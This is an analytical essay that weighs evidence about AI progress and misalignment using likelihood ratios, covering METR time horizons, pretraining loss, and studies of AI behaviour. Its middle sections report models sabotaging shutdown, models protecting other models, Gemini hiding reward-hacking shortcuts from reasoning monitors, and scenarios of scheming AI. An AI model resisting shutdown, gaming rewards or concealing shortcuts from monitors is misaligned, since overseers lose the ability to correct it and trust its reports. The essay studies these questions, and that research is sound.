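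METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its January tasks, but you can also make the comparison without trusting the figure of 27 hours. You only need to accept that the horizon is now above 16 hours. With an error of one doubling, that has a probability of 84% on the four-month trend and 13% on the seven-month trend, a ratio of 6.6. The exact figure adds almost nothing to the evidence for the faster trend, provided that the horizon has passed 16 hours on a comparable scale.

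Some doublings of the time horizon may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming they are all equally hard, and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This could explain some of the rapid growth before 2025, when models were passing through the 2-to-30-minute range. It doesn't obviously explain the growth since, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already beyond that range.

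### Has progress started to level off?

So far the comparison has been between two steady exponential trends. Many people expect AI progress to slow down eventually, and a curve that levels off can look exponential for a long time.

A horizon that starts at one hour, doubles every four months at first, and levels off at 100 hours would reach about 24 hours after 20 months, compared with 32 if there were no ceiling. METR's figure of 27 hours is between the two, so with an error of one doubling, the likelihood ratio between these hypotheses is almost exactly 1. With a ceiling of 10 hours, the horizon would reach only 7.8 hours, and the evidence favours no ceiling by a factor of nearly 5. The data therefore count against a low ceiling but can't yet distinguish a high ceiling from none.

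METR gives much the same reason for not fitting levelling-off curves. It has seen no sign of slowing, and it notes that when only the early part of such a curve is available, small changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. For models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date.

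Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) made a broader comparison, of eight curves on four measures of capability. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. This is close to a comparison of likelihoods, because if errors are normally distributed with a fixed spread, the curve with the smallest total squared error has the highest likelihood. Testing the curves on later data also partly protects against hypotheses fitted after the fact.

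Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's horizon. Separate trends for ordinary models and for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, best described the data. Reasoning models had started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for it.

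The protection is only partial because Epoch chose the eight curves in 2026, already knowing that reasoning models had arrived. None of the eight curves levels off, so the study favours acceleration over a constant pace but doesn't test whether progress will slow. *METR Time Horizons* accepts the faster trend but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once companies can no longer rapidly raise the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning, the training stage in which models practise tasks and are rewarded for success. The measurements up to November are about as probable if that prediction is right as if the faster trend lasts.

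### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Other evidence comes from pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use loss to set common limits.

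Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year before that date and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the computing and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

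The sharp bend counts against the hypothesis that loss is still falling at its old rate. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio because nobody had published a forecast with a margin of error, but we can rank the likelihoods, since a sharp bend is more probable if something changed in early 2026 than if nothing did. We are less confident in the figure of seven than in the direction of the change, because the analysts located the bend after seeing the data and few models came after it.

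The cause of the faster progress is less clear. AI may have begun to speed up AI research, but gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it benefited from two years of research at once and could use computing power that it had been unable to exploit. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

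Both explanations make the bend likely, so the bend does little to favour one over the other. If OpenAI was working through a backlog, the fall in loss should slow once the backlog is used up, but if AI is speeding up research, the fall should continue at its new pace or get steeper. One way to test the two explanations is to write down now how far each predicts loss will fall in 2027.

The bend might also be a product of the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised this possibility. Mowshowitz doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. He also says OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how it divides text into tokens, the units a model predicts. But that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it could more easily have distorted the earlier trend than caused a bend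 in 2026.

Even a real bend need not mean that AI systems are becoming useful faster. Mowshowitz points out that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Yet on METR's January tasks, the horizon rose from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to more than 3.5 hours for GPT-5, a factor of about 60. Most of that improvement came from later stages of training. Kaplan (2026) adds Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and likewise notes that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning.

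The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend and broad measures of capability did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that the gap may arise because models differ in how well they use many tokens of output. Loss measures predictions one token at a time, whereas capability tests let a model write at length, so the two could easily diverge. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed research note. Until someone tests it, the loss data are better evidence of faster progress in pretraining than in AI as a whole.

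### Fast progress and runaway progress

A horizon that doubles every four months is growing fast, but in a runaway acceleration each doubling would also take less time than the one before. METR's 27-hour figure is consistent with both patterns. A horizon grows from 1 hour to 27 in 20 months if it doubles every 4.2 months, or if the first doubling takes 5.1 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Both curves give that figure the same likelihood, but the second becomes infinite in the middle of 2029.

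Earlier measurements would not have helped much to tell the steady curve from the accelerating one. After ten months the steady curve is at 5.2 hours and the accelerating one at 4.2, a difference well within METR's margin of error. By November 2027, however, the steady curve would be at about 200 hours and the accelerating one at about 700, far enough apart for a good measurement to favour one of them.

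Some evidence counts against forecasts of even faster progress. The scenario *AI 2027* included a graph in which the time horizon for 80% success reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) called this strong evidence against the graph. Similarly, ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models would reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025, and concluded from GPT-5 that progress had been somewhat faster than before but not much faster. The same measurements can favour a four-month doubling time over both a seven-month one and an even shorter one.

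It is also unclear how far the trend extends beyond METR's tasks, which mostly involve programming and have answers a computer can check. Companies can train models directly on this kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests from the November update that required more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

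Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the most detailed case that such charts mislead. Naam compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable models of September 2026, the chart implied a horizon of nearly 27 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate for its own work was about 12 minutes.

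A large gap does not by itself count against fast growth. If real work is always 33 times harder than the tests, its horizon will be 33 times shorter but will double just as often. Naam's more important finding is that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicted. Four months is a short period, and Naam had to convert scores on a different index into METR's horizons. Still, the widening gap favours slower progress on real work than on the tests over equally fast progress on both, and it is compatible with everything METR measured.

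Runaway acceleration also requires better AI to speed up AI research enough that AI improves at an increasing rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses part of this, but Anthropic redacted some of the evidence. METR explains that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can estimate how probable METR's conclusion would be under each hypothesis, but not how probable the underlying evidence would be.

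Inferring catastrophe from fast progress requires still more assumptions. Someone who thinks AI will be dangerous and someone who thinks people will keep control of it may both expect a four-month doubling, in which case METR's figures don't favour either view. The figures are evidence about catastrophe only for people who think faster progress makes it more likely, and the stronger they think that link is, the stronger the evidence.

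Before the Olympiad result, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his credence in a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise to superhuman AI, from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3. Given his overall forecast of an 8% chance of gold, this implies a 13% chance of gold if takeoff will be hard and a 6% chance if it won't. Someone who thinks an AI's skill at contest mathematics is unrelated to takeoff speed would give gold the same probability either way, so the medal wouldn't change their credence in a hard takeoff.

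## Evidence for misalignment-prone AI

Forecasters can extrapolate AI capabilities from past trends, but misalignment has no comparable trend. Nor does either the misalignment-prone hypothesis or its rival predict how often a model should misbehave. Researchers therefore have to estimate likelihoods from experiments in which they change one feature of a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

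Suppose researchers train a model to value its own survival, and it then interferes with being switched off in 30% of test runs. If an ordinary model also interferes in one run, whether this favours the hypothesis that it has a survival drive too depends on how often models without such a drive would interfere. If they would do so in 3% of runs, the likelihood ratio is 10, but if they would do so in 30%, the ratio is 1 and the run favours neither hypothesis. Researchers can estimate this rate with a control condition, which leaves out the suspected cause and keeps everything else the same.

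### Models that resist being switched off

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when Palisade had warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did the same less often.

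These models might have a drive to preserve themselves. Or they might have had two conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, and no clear indication of which had priority. Sabotage is fairly likely either way, so Palisade's result did little to favour one explanation over the other. In 2025 researchers tried to separate the two by rewriting the instructions, and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*

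The researchers ran each version of the test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the shutdown came as a surprise, the model complied immediately in only 7% of runs. When they warned it of the shutdown and told it to comply, the figure rose to 84%. When they added that this instruction took precedence over all others, the figure reached 100%. It stayed at 100% when they told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. In a control condition, they used the original instructions but asked for the shutdown only after the model had submitted its answers, and it always complied.

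| Version of the test | Expected with a strong survival drive | Expected if priority was unclear | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise shutdown during the task | Resistance | Frequent resistance | 7% |
| Advance warning and an instruction to comply | Resistance | Less resistance | 84% |
| Shutdown explicitly comes first | Some resistance | Compliance | 100% |
| The same, and the model will be wiped | More resistance | Compliance | 100% |
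| Shutdown after the task | Resistance | Compliance | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs in each of the last three versions.

Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The 7% figure therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. Sometimes the model just stopped, apparently because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The researchers corrected that misunderstanding in the same message that clarified the priority, so some of the rise from 84% to 100% may have come from explaining how to comply.

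How strongly the 100% compliance rate favours unclear priority over a survival drive depends on how often the drive would override clear instructions. If it would do so in 1% of runs, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The chance is close to 1 if unclear priority was the only problem, so the likelihood ratio is about 23,000. But if the drive would override clear instructions only once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no resistance is 37%, and the ratio falls to 2.7. A drive too weak ever to override a clear instruction would also result in full compliance. Google DeepMind therefore allows that the models may have a mild preference for self-preservation, and concludes that this test alone should not change anyone's mind much about self-preservation.

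Even the ratio of 23,000 applies only to one wording of the instructions. A thousand runs with that wording measure precisely how the model responds to it, but they reveal little about how it would respond to another. Palisade had meanwhile run a follow-up that varied the wording of the instructions and their placement in either the user's message or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). Clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and found that it did work less well.

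We would expect a survival drive to leave some resistance. Google DeepMind reasonably answers that behaviour so sensitive to wording is evidence against a strong and robust drive. But if researchers took any resistance that remained after a clarification to show only that the clarification was not clear enough, no result could count against the unclear-priority hypothesis. To prevent this, they could ask people who haven't seen the results to rate how clear each set of instructions is, and then check whether resistance falls as rated clarity rises.

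The models may also not have believed the shutdown was real. Gemini's written reasoning often treated the notice as part of a puzzle. Among runs where it failed to comply at once, its reasoning raised this possibility in 33% of those in the surprise version and 89% of those in the version with a warning. Replying to a commenter, one of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room. If you reach for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game, you will probably assume the announcement is part of the game.

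That is plausible, but Google DeepMind gives no matching figure for the runs in which the model complied. If Gemini was just as suspicious in those runs, suspicion doesn't explain why it resisted in the others. Suspicion also weakens the test in which the researchers threatened to wipe the model. A model that didn't believe the threat would have no reason to resist, even if it had a survival drive, so full compliance is more likely under the drive hypothesis than it first seems.

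### Staying on to finish the job

Many goals give an agent the same reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve them once it is off. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post thought that instrumental convergence explained the results better than unclear instructions did. In the commenter's view, the model recognises that it can't finish the maths if it is shut down, but gives this less weight than an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. The commenter expected this weighting to change as companies train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful means to an end.

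Another commenter replied that resisting shutdown to complete a task the user has just set is different from a general tendency toward self-preservation that persists across tasks. If developers can control a model's goals through its instructions, they can also tell it that shutdown always comes first. The commenter was much more worried about goals that a model acquires in training and keeps regardless of its instructions.

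Both views predict every result in the table. The two commenters also expected the same result from a further test, in which the model is given a general instruction to obey the user's intent. The first guessed that this would not stop the resistance, because developers would have to mention shutdown specifically. The second agreed, but thought the reason was that a model in such a strange situation can't tell what the user intends. If they are right about the result, the test would favour neither explanation.

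A third commenter proposed a more useful test, in which the model gets its competing goal from training instead of instructions. If the model then resisted shutdown for the sake of that goal, conflicting instructions could not be the reason. The test would therefore separate confusion from instrumental reasoning, even if the people arguing about them expected the same result. One of the Google DeepMind researchers expected resistance to be stronger in such a test.

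*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that instrumental convergence makes AI catastrophically difficult to shut down only under substantial further assumptions about what agents' final goals are and how much weight each has. Gemini's behaviour illustrates why the weights matter. Finishing the maths gave it a reason to stay on, but it allowed shutdown every time the researchers clearly ranked shutdown above finishing.

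Self-preservation also can't easily explain why a model would protect other models, as Fortune (2026) reported that models did in University of California research. The researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing a human instinct to protect others, learned from human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or even something like solidarity among AIs. Models protected others more often when they knew that other models existed in the scenario, but all three explanations predict that. A control with a threatened human employee would be more informative, because a general aversion to harm should lead the model to protect the employee too, whereas solidarity among AIs should not.

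### Wrong aims or a hot mess

A model could also misbehave because it is erratic, even if it understands its instructions and has no unintended aim. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, which it calls being a hot mess.

They gave models the same question many times and divided the average error into two parts:

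error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. If the right answer is 10 and a model always outputs 7, its average squared error is 9, all of it from bias. If another model outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half, its average squared error is also 9, but all of it comes from variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

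Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about the model's attitude to safety-related matters, such as being switched off. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. They call this their most robust finding and consider it evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of goals nobody trained for.

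Inconsistent errors would count against a stable unintended aim if such an aim caused the errors, because it should then cause the same ones repeatedly. But most of these tests measured ability. A model that secretly wanted power would have no particular reason to get chemistry questions wrong, and when it did, it would probably be for the same reasons as a well-meaning model. If so, inconsistent errors in chemistry are about as probable under the misalignment-prone hypothesis as under its rival, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

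*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes a similar objection, distinguishing errors due to a lack of ability from errors due to what a model tends to do. It also notes that a model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would score as highly incoherent, even though it almost never made a mistake. The study's team conceded in a reply that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. They said they had measured something closer to "cross-sample error-consistency", and that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment.

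The questions about safety-related attitudes are more relevant to unintended aims. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 an open-ended question about being disconnected, it responded differently almost every time. A model that had a strong survival drive and expressed it openly would presumably answer more consistently, so the variation is evidence against such a drive. It is weak evidence about how the model would behave during an actual shutdown, and weaker still if the model conceals its aims.

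There is also a dispute about whether longer reasoning makes models inconsistent. Hard questions take longer and might produce more varied answers anyway. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were still more inconsistent, though about equally accurate. But *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long argument can support several. Longer attempts would then lead to more varied answers whoever was answering.

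In the study's better test of this question, the researchers themselves gave models a larger reasoning budget, and inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning by itself made models inconsistent, inconsistency should have risen. The result favours the view that long attempts and inconsistent answers have a common cause, such as a question that leaves room for several arguments. It isn't decisive, because a larger budget may also help a model find and correct its mistakes, as Hägele and colleagues suggest.

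They also separate two sources of bias. A model may depart from its training objective, or that objective may depart from what its developers wanted. They think their tasks contained little of the second, and worry that it would be the main source of bias in capable models trained on badly specified objectives. Their study therefore has little bearing on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by taking a shortcut its developers didn't intend.

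### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

Google ran into this problem when it mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training, as *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reported in October. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the details. The training run was small and was not part of any model that Google released.

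During training, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. We would expect this whether the penalty had made shortcuts rarer or had taught the model not to mention them, so the fall on its own favours neither explanation. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If mentioned and unmentioned shortcuts had become rarer at the same rate, this share would have stayed at about 11%.

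The rise in the silent share doesn't quite prove that the model learned to hide its shortcuts. Suppose there were 1,000 shortcuts at first, 888 of them mentioned and 112 silent. If the penalty had eliminated 61% of the mentioned ones and left the silent ones alone, 346 and 112 would remain, and the silent share would have risen to 24% without any new hiding. Google's other figures make this explanation unlikely. The silent share went well above 24%, and features of the model's solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, which is improbable if the penalty was making shortcuts rarer.

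In a comparable Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model mentioned reward hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google needed this control to judge how probable the 61% fall in the penalized run would have been without pressure on the reasoning, since models might talk less about shortcuts as training goes on anyway. Both runs were small, so the exact percentages might not recur, but the direction of the effect is fairly convincing.

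We can use these figures to work out how much a monitor learns from reading a model's reasoning, if we assume that a model that takes no shortcut never mentions taking one. At the start of training, a model that took a shortcut would fail to mention it 11.2% of the time. Reasoning with no mention of a shortcut therefore favoured "no shortcut" over "shortcut" by a factor of 1/0.112, or about 9, just above Royall's benchmark for fairly strong evidence. By the end of training, the ratio had fallen to 1/0.364, or about 2.7, so the same reasoning was much weaker evidence that the model had taken no shortcut.

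Google DeepMind read Gemini's reasoning after it resisted shutdown and found that the reasoning always referred to finishing the task or saving progress. This favours task completion over a survival drive as the explanation only to the extent that a survival drive would have shown up in the reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning. The compliance rates don't depend on the reasoning, so they are stronger evidence for Google DeepMind's case.

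The Argon finding gives some support to the misalignment-prone hypothesis over the intended-aims hypothesis, since training made a behaviour more common while the developers were penalising it. A defender of the intended-aims hypothesis can reply that Google made a mistake, and that developers who know about the problem can avoid applying such penalties to the reasoning. The finding is stronger evidence for a narrower claim, that penalising what a model writes about its shortcuts can hide them instead of stopping them.

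### Failures that training can reduce

The most encouraging evidence comes from attempts to fix misbehaviour. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) reports that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

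This evidence is clearly more likely if developers can reduce a failure once they know how to measure it than if current training produces failures that are hard to remove. It is also more likely if AI can help with alignment research than if this work still depends on human experts for its best ideas.

It does much less to favour the intended-aims hypothesis over the misalignment-prone one. The models had the failures to begin with, as the misalignment-prone hypothesis predicts, although unclear instructions or a lack of ability might explain some of them. A model is also likely to score lower on a test of deception whether it has become more honest or just better at passing the test. The accident at Google shows that a model can get better at passing a test without becoming more honest. To tell which has happened, researchers need a measure of deception that wasn't used to choose the remedy,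 just as Google needed to look at the solutions as well as the reasoning.

The same applies when a model passes a test without any remedy. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it. This favours the intended-aims hypothesis over the version of the rival hypothesis in which misaligned models misbehave openly. How much it counts against the rival hypothesis as a whole depends on how much weight we should give to the version in which misaligned models conceal their misalignment.

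### Saying in advance what a result would show

People who disagree about misalignment can often explain any result once they have seen it. Skeptics can say that a model resisted shutdown because its instructions were unclear, while people who expect misalignment can say that a model complied because it was hiding its aims. Either explanation may be right, but it would be more convincing if someone had committed to it beforehand.

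In *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated a roughly 25% chance that the first AIs able to replace top human experts would be schemers, meaning AIs that pretend to be aligned while plotting against their developers to gain power. He also asked how much the evidence available by the time such AIs exist was likely to change that estimate.

Such statements have to be consistent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone starts with a credence of 25%, thinks there is a 20% chance of catching a model in a particular kind of plot, and would raise their credence to 65% if that happened. Their credence must then fall to 15% if no model is caught, because the average of the two possible credences, weighted by the probability of each outcome, has to equal the original 25%.

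These numbers also imply likelihoods. The person must think that the plot would be discovered 52% of the time if the AIs are schemers and about 9% of the time if they are not, a ratio of 5.6. Someone who won't assign a probability to scheming can ignore the 25% and argue about the 52% and the 9%. Researchers could estimate the 9% by running the same search on models they have good reason to think are harmless. The 52% is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be schemers. Researchers can train models to scheme, but these may be easier to catch than models that became schemers by accident.

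Shutdown tests are well suited to such commitments because researchers can vary them easily. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at any chosen point in a recorded task. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it, or ask for a check that the request carries the trusted operator's signature. An agent that suspects a trick can therefore check, which it could not easily do in Palisade's test.

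Before running the test, each side could predict how often agents that hesitate will stop once the signature proves genuine. Someone who thinks resistance comes from suspicion might say 90%, and someone who thinks it comes from a survival drive might say 40%. Each agent that stopped would then favour suspicion by a factor of 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each that carried on would favour a survival drive by a factor of 0.6/0.1, or 6. If the agents were independent, three that stopped would favour suspicion by a factor of about 11, above Royall's benchmark of 8, but one more that carried on would reduce the ratio to about 1.9.

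## Evidence that both sides predict

In some stories about AI catastrophe, everything looks fine until the end. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, describes one from the scenario *AI 2027*. A superintelligent AI waits until its developers seem to have solved alignment, brings about medical cures and wealth, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. We should expect good test results for the next few years whether that story is true or AI is safe, so those results would favour neither hypothesis.

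*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, generalizes this point, arguing that any precise probability of AI catastrophe reflects a person's starting assumptions and not the world.

### The argument from equal prediction

The essay calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks arrive at roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The argument that AI catastrophe has no canonical probability runs like this:

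1. An account of AI that ends in catastrophe and an account that ends in safety can both predict everything we have observed so far.
2. If they do, the likelihood ratio between them is about 1.
3. So the posterior odds stay close to the prior odds.
4. Reasonable frameworks assign very different prior odds.
5. The probability of catastrophe therefore depends mainly on the framework.

Belief inertia has a different cause, since there the evidence shifts every member of a credal set, whereas here it shifts nobody.

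To explain why the priors differ, the author compares frameworks to programming languages. A theory that takes a short program to express in one language may take a long one in another, and a common formal rule gives shorter programs higher priors. In the author's example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about people welcoming an asteroid because it might make them immortal. Catastrophe through misaligned AI is the simple default in the asteroid framework but takes a long and clumsy explanation in the surgery framework.

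Averaging over many models can leave the disagreement almost unchanged. Suppose one group of models puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and another at 2%, and two people use frameworks that each make a different group 10 bits simpler. Each bit doubles the prior odds, so one person gives the high-risk group odds of 1,024 to 1 and the other gives it 1 to 1,024. After averaging, they put the chance of catastrophe at 79.9% and 2.1%. The author thinks models in between would not help much, because a change of framework makes whole groups of models simpler or more complex at once.

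The author thinks some numbers are better than others, because the length of the program needed to translate between two frameworks limits how far apart they can be. But nobody has written either framework as a program, so we don't know whether the gap is 10 bits or half a bit. The author also concedes that Bostrom and Yudkowsky are only illustrations. Bostrom's paper works through probabilities of catastrophe from 1% to 99% without choosing one.

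Writers often define an existential catastrophe as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The essay also argues that no finite stretch of history can show that a loss is permanent, because humanity might recover later. Any program that sorts simulated futures into catastrophic and safe must stop after a finite time, so it will misjudge some of them. This is a problem for that definition, but not for "no humans are alive in 2100", which could be checked in that year.

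### Why asteroids are different

The essay counts the probability of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact as canonical, although no such impact has happened in recorded history. Astronomers agree on how objects move under gravity, and routine measurements of an asteroid's position are direct evidence of whether it will hit the Earth.

Suppose astronomers know only that an asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 100 Earth-widths long, with the Earth on it, and treat every point as equally probable. The chance of impact is 1%. Better measurements then shorten the line to 10 Earth-widths, and the Earth is still on it. The Earth was certain to stay on the line if the asteroid is going to hit, but had only a 9 in 99 chance of doing so if the asteroid is going to miss. The likelihood ratio is therefore 11, and the chance of impact rises to 10%. Both hypotheses predict that the asteroid won't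 have hit yet, so observing that it hasn't doesn't change the chance of impact.

One commenter argued that aliens whose planet had never been struck by anything could still use physics to predict what would happen if they saw a moon-sized object heading straight for them. The commenter thought AI was similar because we know a great deal about algorithms, economics and geopolitics. People on both sides of the argument appeal to that knowledge, and the commenter thought an ideal reasoner could use it to overcome almost any prior.

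The author agreed about the aliens, because the aliens would already understand the mechanism. For AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Even a large amount of evidence helps only if the competing hypotheses predict it differently. If "doom through deceptive AI" and "safety through good institutions" both predict today's algorithms and economies, then no number of facts about these will help us choose between the two hypotheses.

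That answer is correct, but it proves less than the author needs. For any theory, we can invent a rival that agrees with it about the past and disagrees about the future. On one such rival, asteroids obey gravity until next March and then swerve. Every measurement so far fits this theory as well as the ordinary one, and astronomers ignore it because they find it absurd, not because the data contradict it. So the asteroid's probability is canonical partly because astronomers share a prior.

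It is therefore easy to construct two hypotheses that predict the same evidence, but we can't assume that the views people actually hold do so. Someone who expects catastrophe usually also has opinions about how training works and how companies behave under pressure, and these opinions have implications for what happens before any catastrophe. The commenter seems right that such opinions can be tested against ordinary evidence, but the author is right that this evidence may not extend to the last step, from a world in which AI is powerful and often misaligned to one in which it kills everybody.

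### Would a thousand safe years count?

The essay even claims that a thousand years of safe AI would leave the priors unchanged. This is true only for a theory that gives catastrophe almost no chance of happening in that time. If one theory gives AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity each year and another gives it no chance, twenty years of survival favour the second by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.95²⁰, or about 2.8. The ratio passes Royall's benchmark of 8 after 41 years and reaches about 10²² after a thousand.

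A defender of the essay could say that the danger begins only when AI passes some threshold of ability. If AI stayed below that threshold for a thousand years, our survival would not be evidence either way. But if AI far more capable than people had been running for most of that time, our survival would be very strong evidence against the theory.

If a theory made our survival improbable, our survival counts against it, even though nobody would have been around to observe the alternative. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues against the view that this biases the historical record when we use it to estimate catastrophic risks.

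Some people who worry about AI do give dates. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who thinks there is perhaps a 20% chance that misalignment will make normal life impossible within a year. Suppose a sceptic says 1%. If life is still normal in November 2027, that will favour the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.8, or about 1.2. If misalignment has made normal life impossible by then, that will favour Shlegeris by a factor of 20. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, predicts that AI will not have killed all humans by 2030. Survival to 2030 would only slightly favour Marcus over somebody who had put the risk of extinction at 20%, and it would not test Shlegeris's forecast, which is about the end of normal life.

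### One observation, two directions

The essay's other main claim is that the same observation can increase disagreement between people with different frameworks. Suppose a company releases a model that finds many zero-day exploits, which are security flaws unknown to the software's makers. Someone in the alignment framework becomes more worried because they conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than our control of it, while someone in the surgery framework becomes less worried because they expect the warning to push governments to regulate in time.

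Suppose that in the alignment framework, the discovery has a probability of 0.6 if AI will end in catastrophe and 0.3 if it won't. In the surgery framework, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.6, because most worlds that end safely had a warning. If both people start with a 50% probability of catastrophe, the first person's rises to 67% and the second's falls to 33%. But the discovery had an overall probability of 0.45 in both frameworks, so it isn't evidence for one framework over the other.

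This can happen only because "AI will end in catastrophe" is a composite hypothesis, and the two people weight its versions differently. If they agreed on its likelihood, they would have to move in the same direction. It is therefore useful to compare what each framework predicts next. If strict regulation within two years has a probability of 0.7 under the surgery framework and 0.2 under the alignment framework, then regulation would favour the surgery framework by a factor of 3.5, and its absence would favour the alignment framework by a factor of about 2.7.

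The essay models long disputes as a random walk, in which each new finding moves two people one step closer together or one step further apart. If they start 10 steps apart and a share q of findings drives them apart, they need on average 10/(1 − 2q) findings to agree. They need 10 findings if q is zero, 50 if it is 40%, and 500 if it is 49%. If q is above half, they should expect to end up further apart than they began. The essay concludes that agreement would come much too late to be useful, but this follows only if q is close to half or more, and nobody has measured it.

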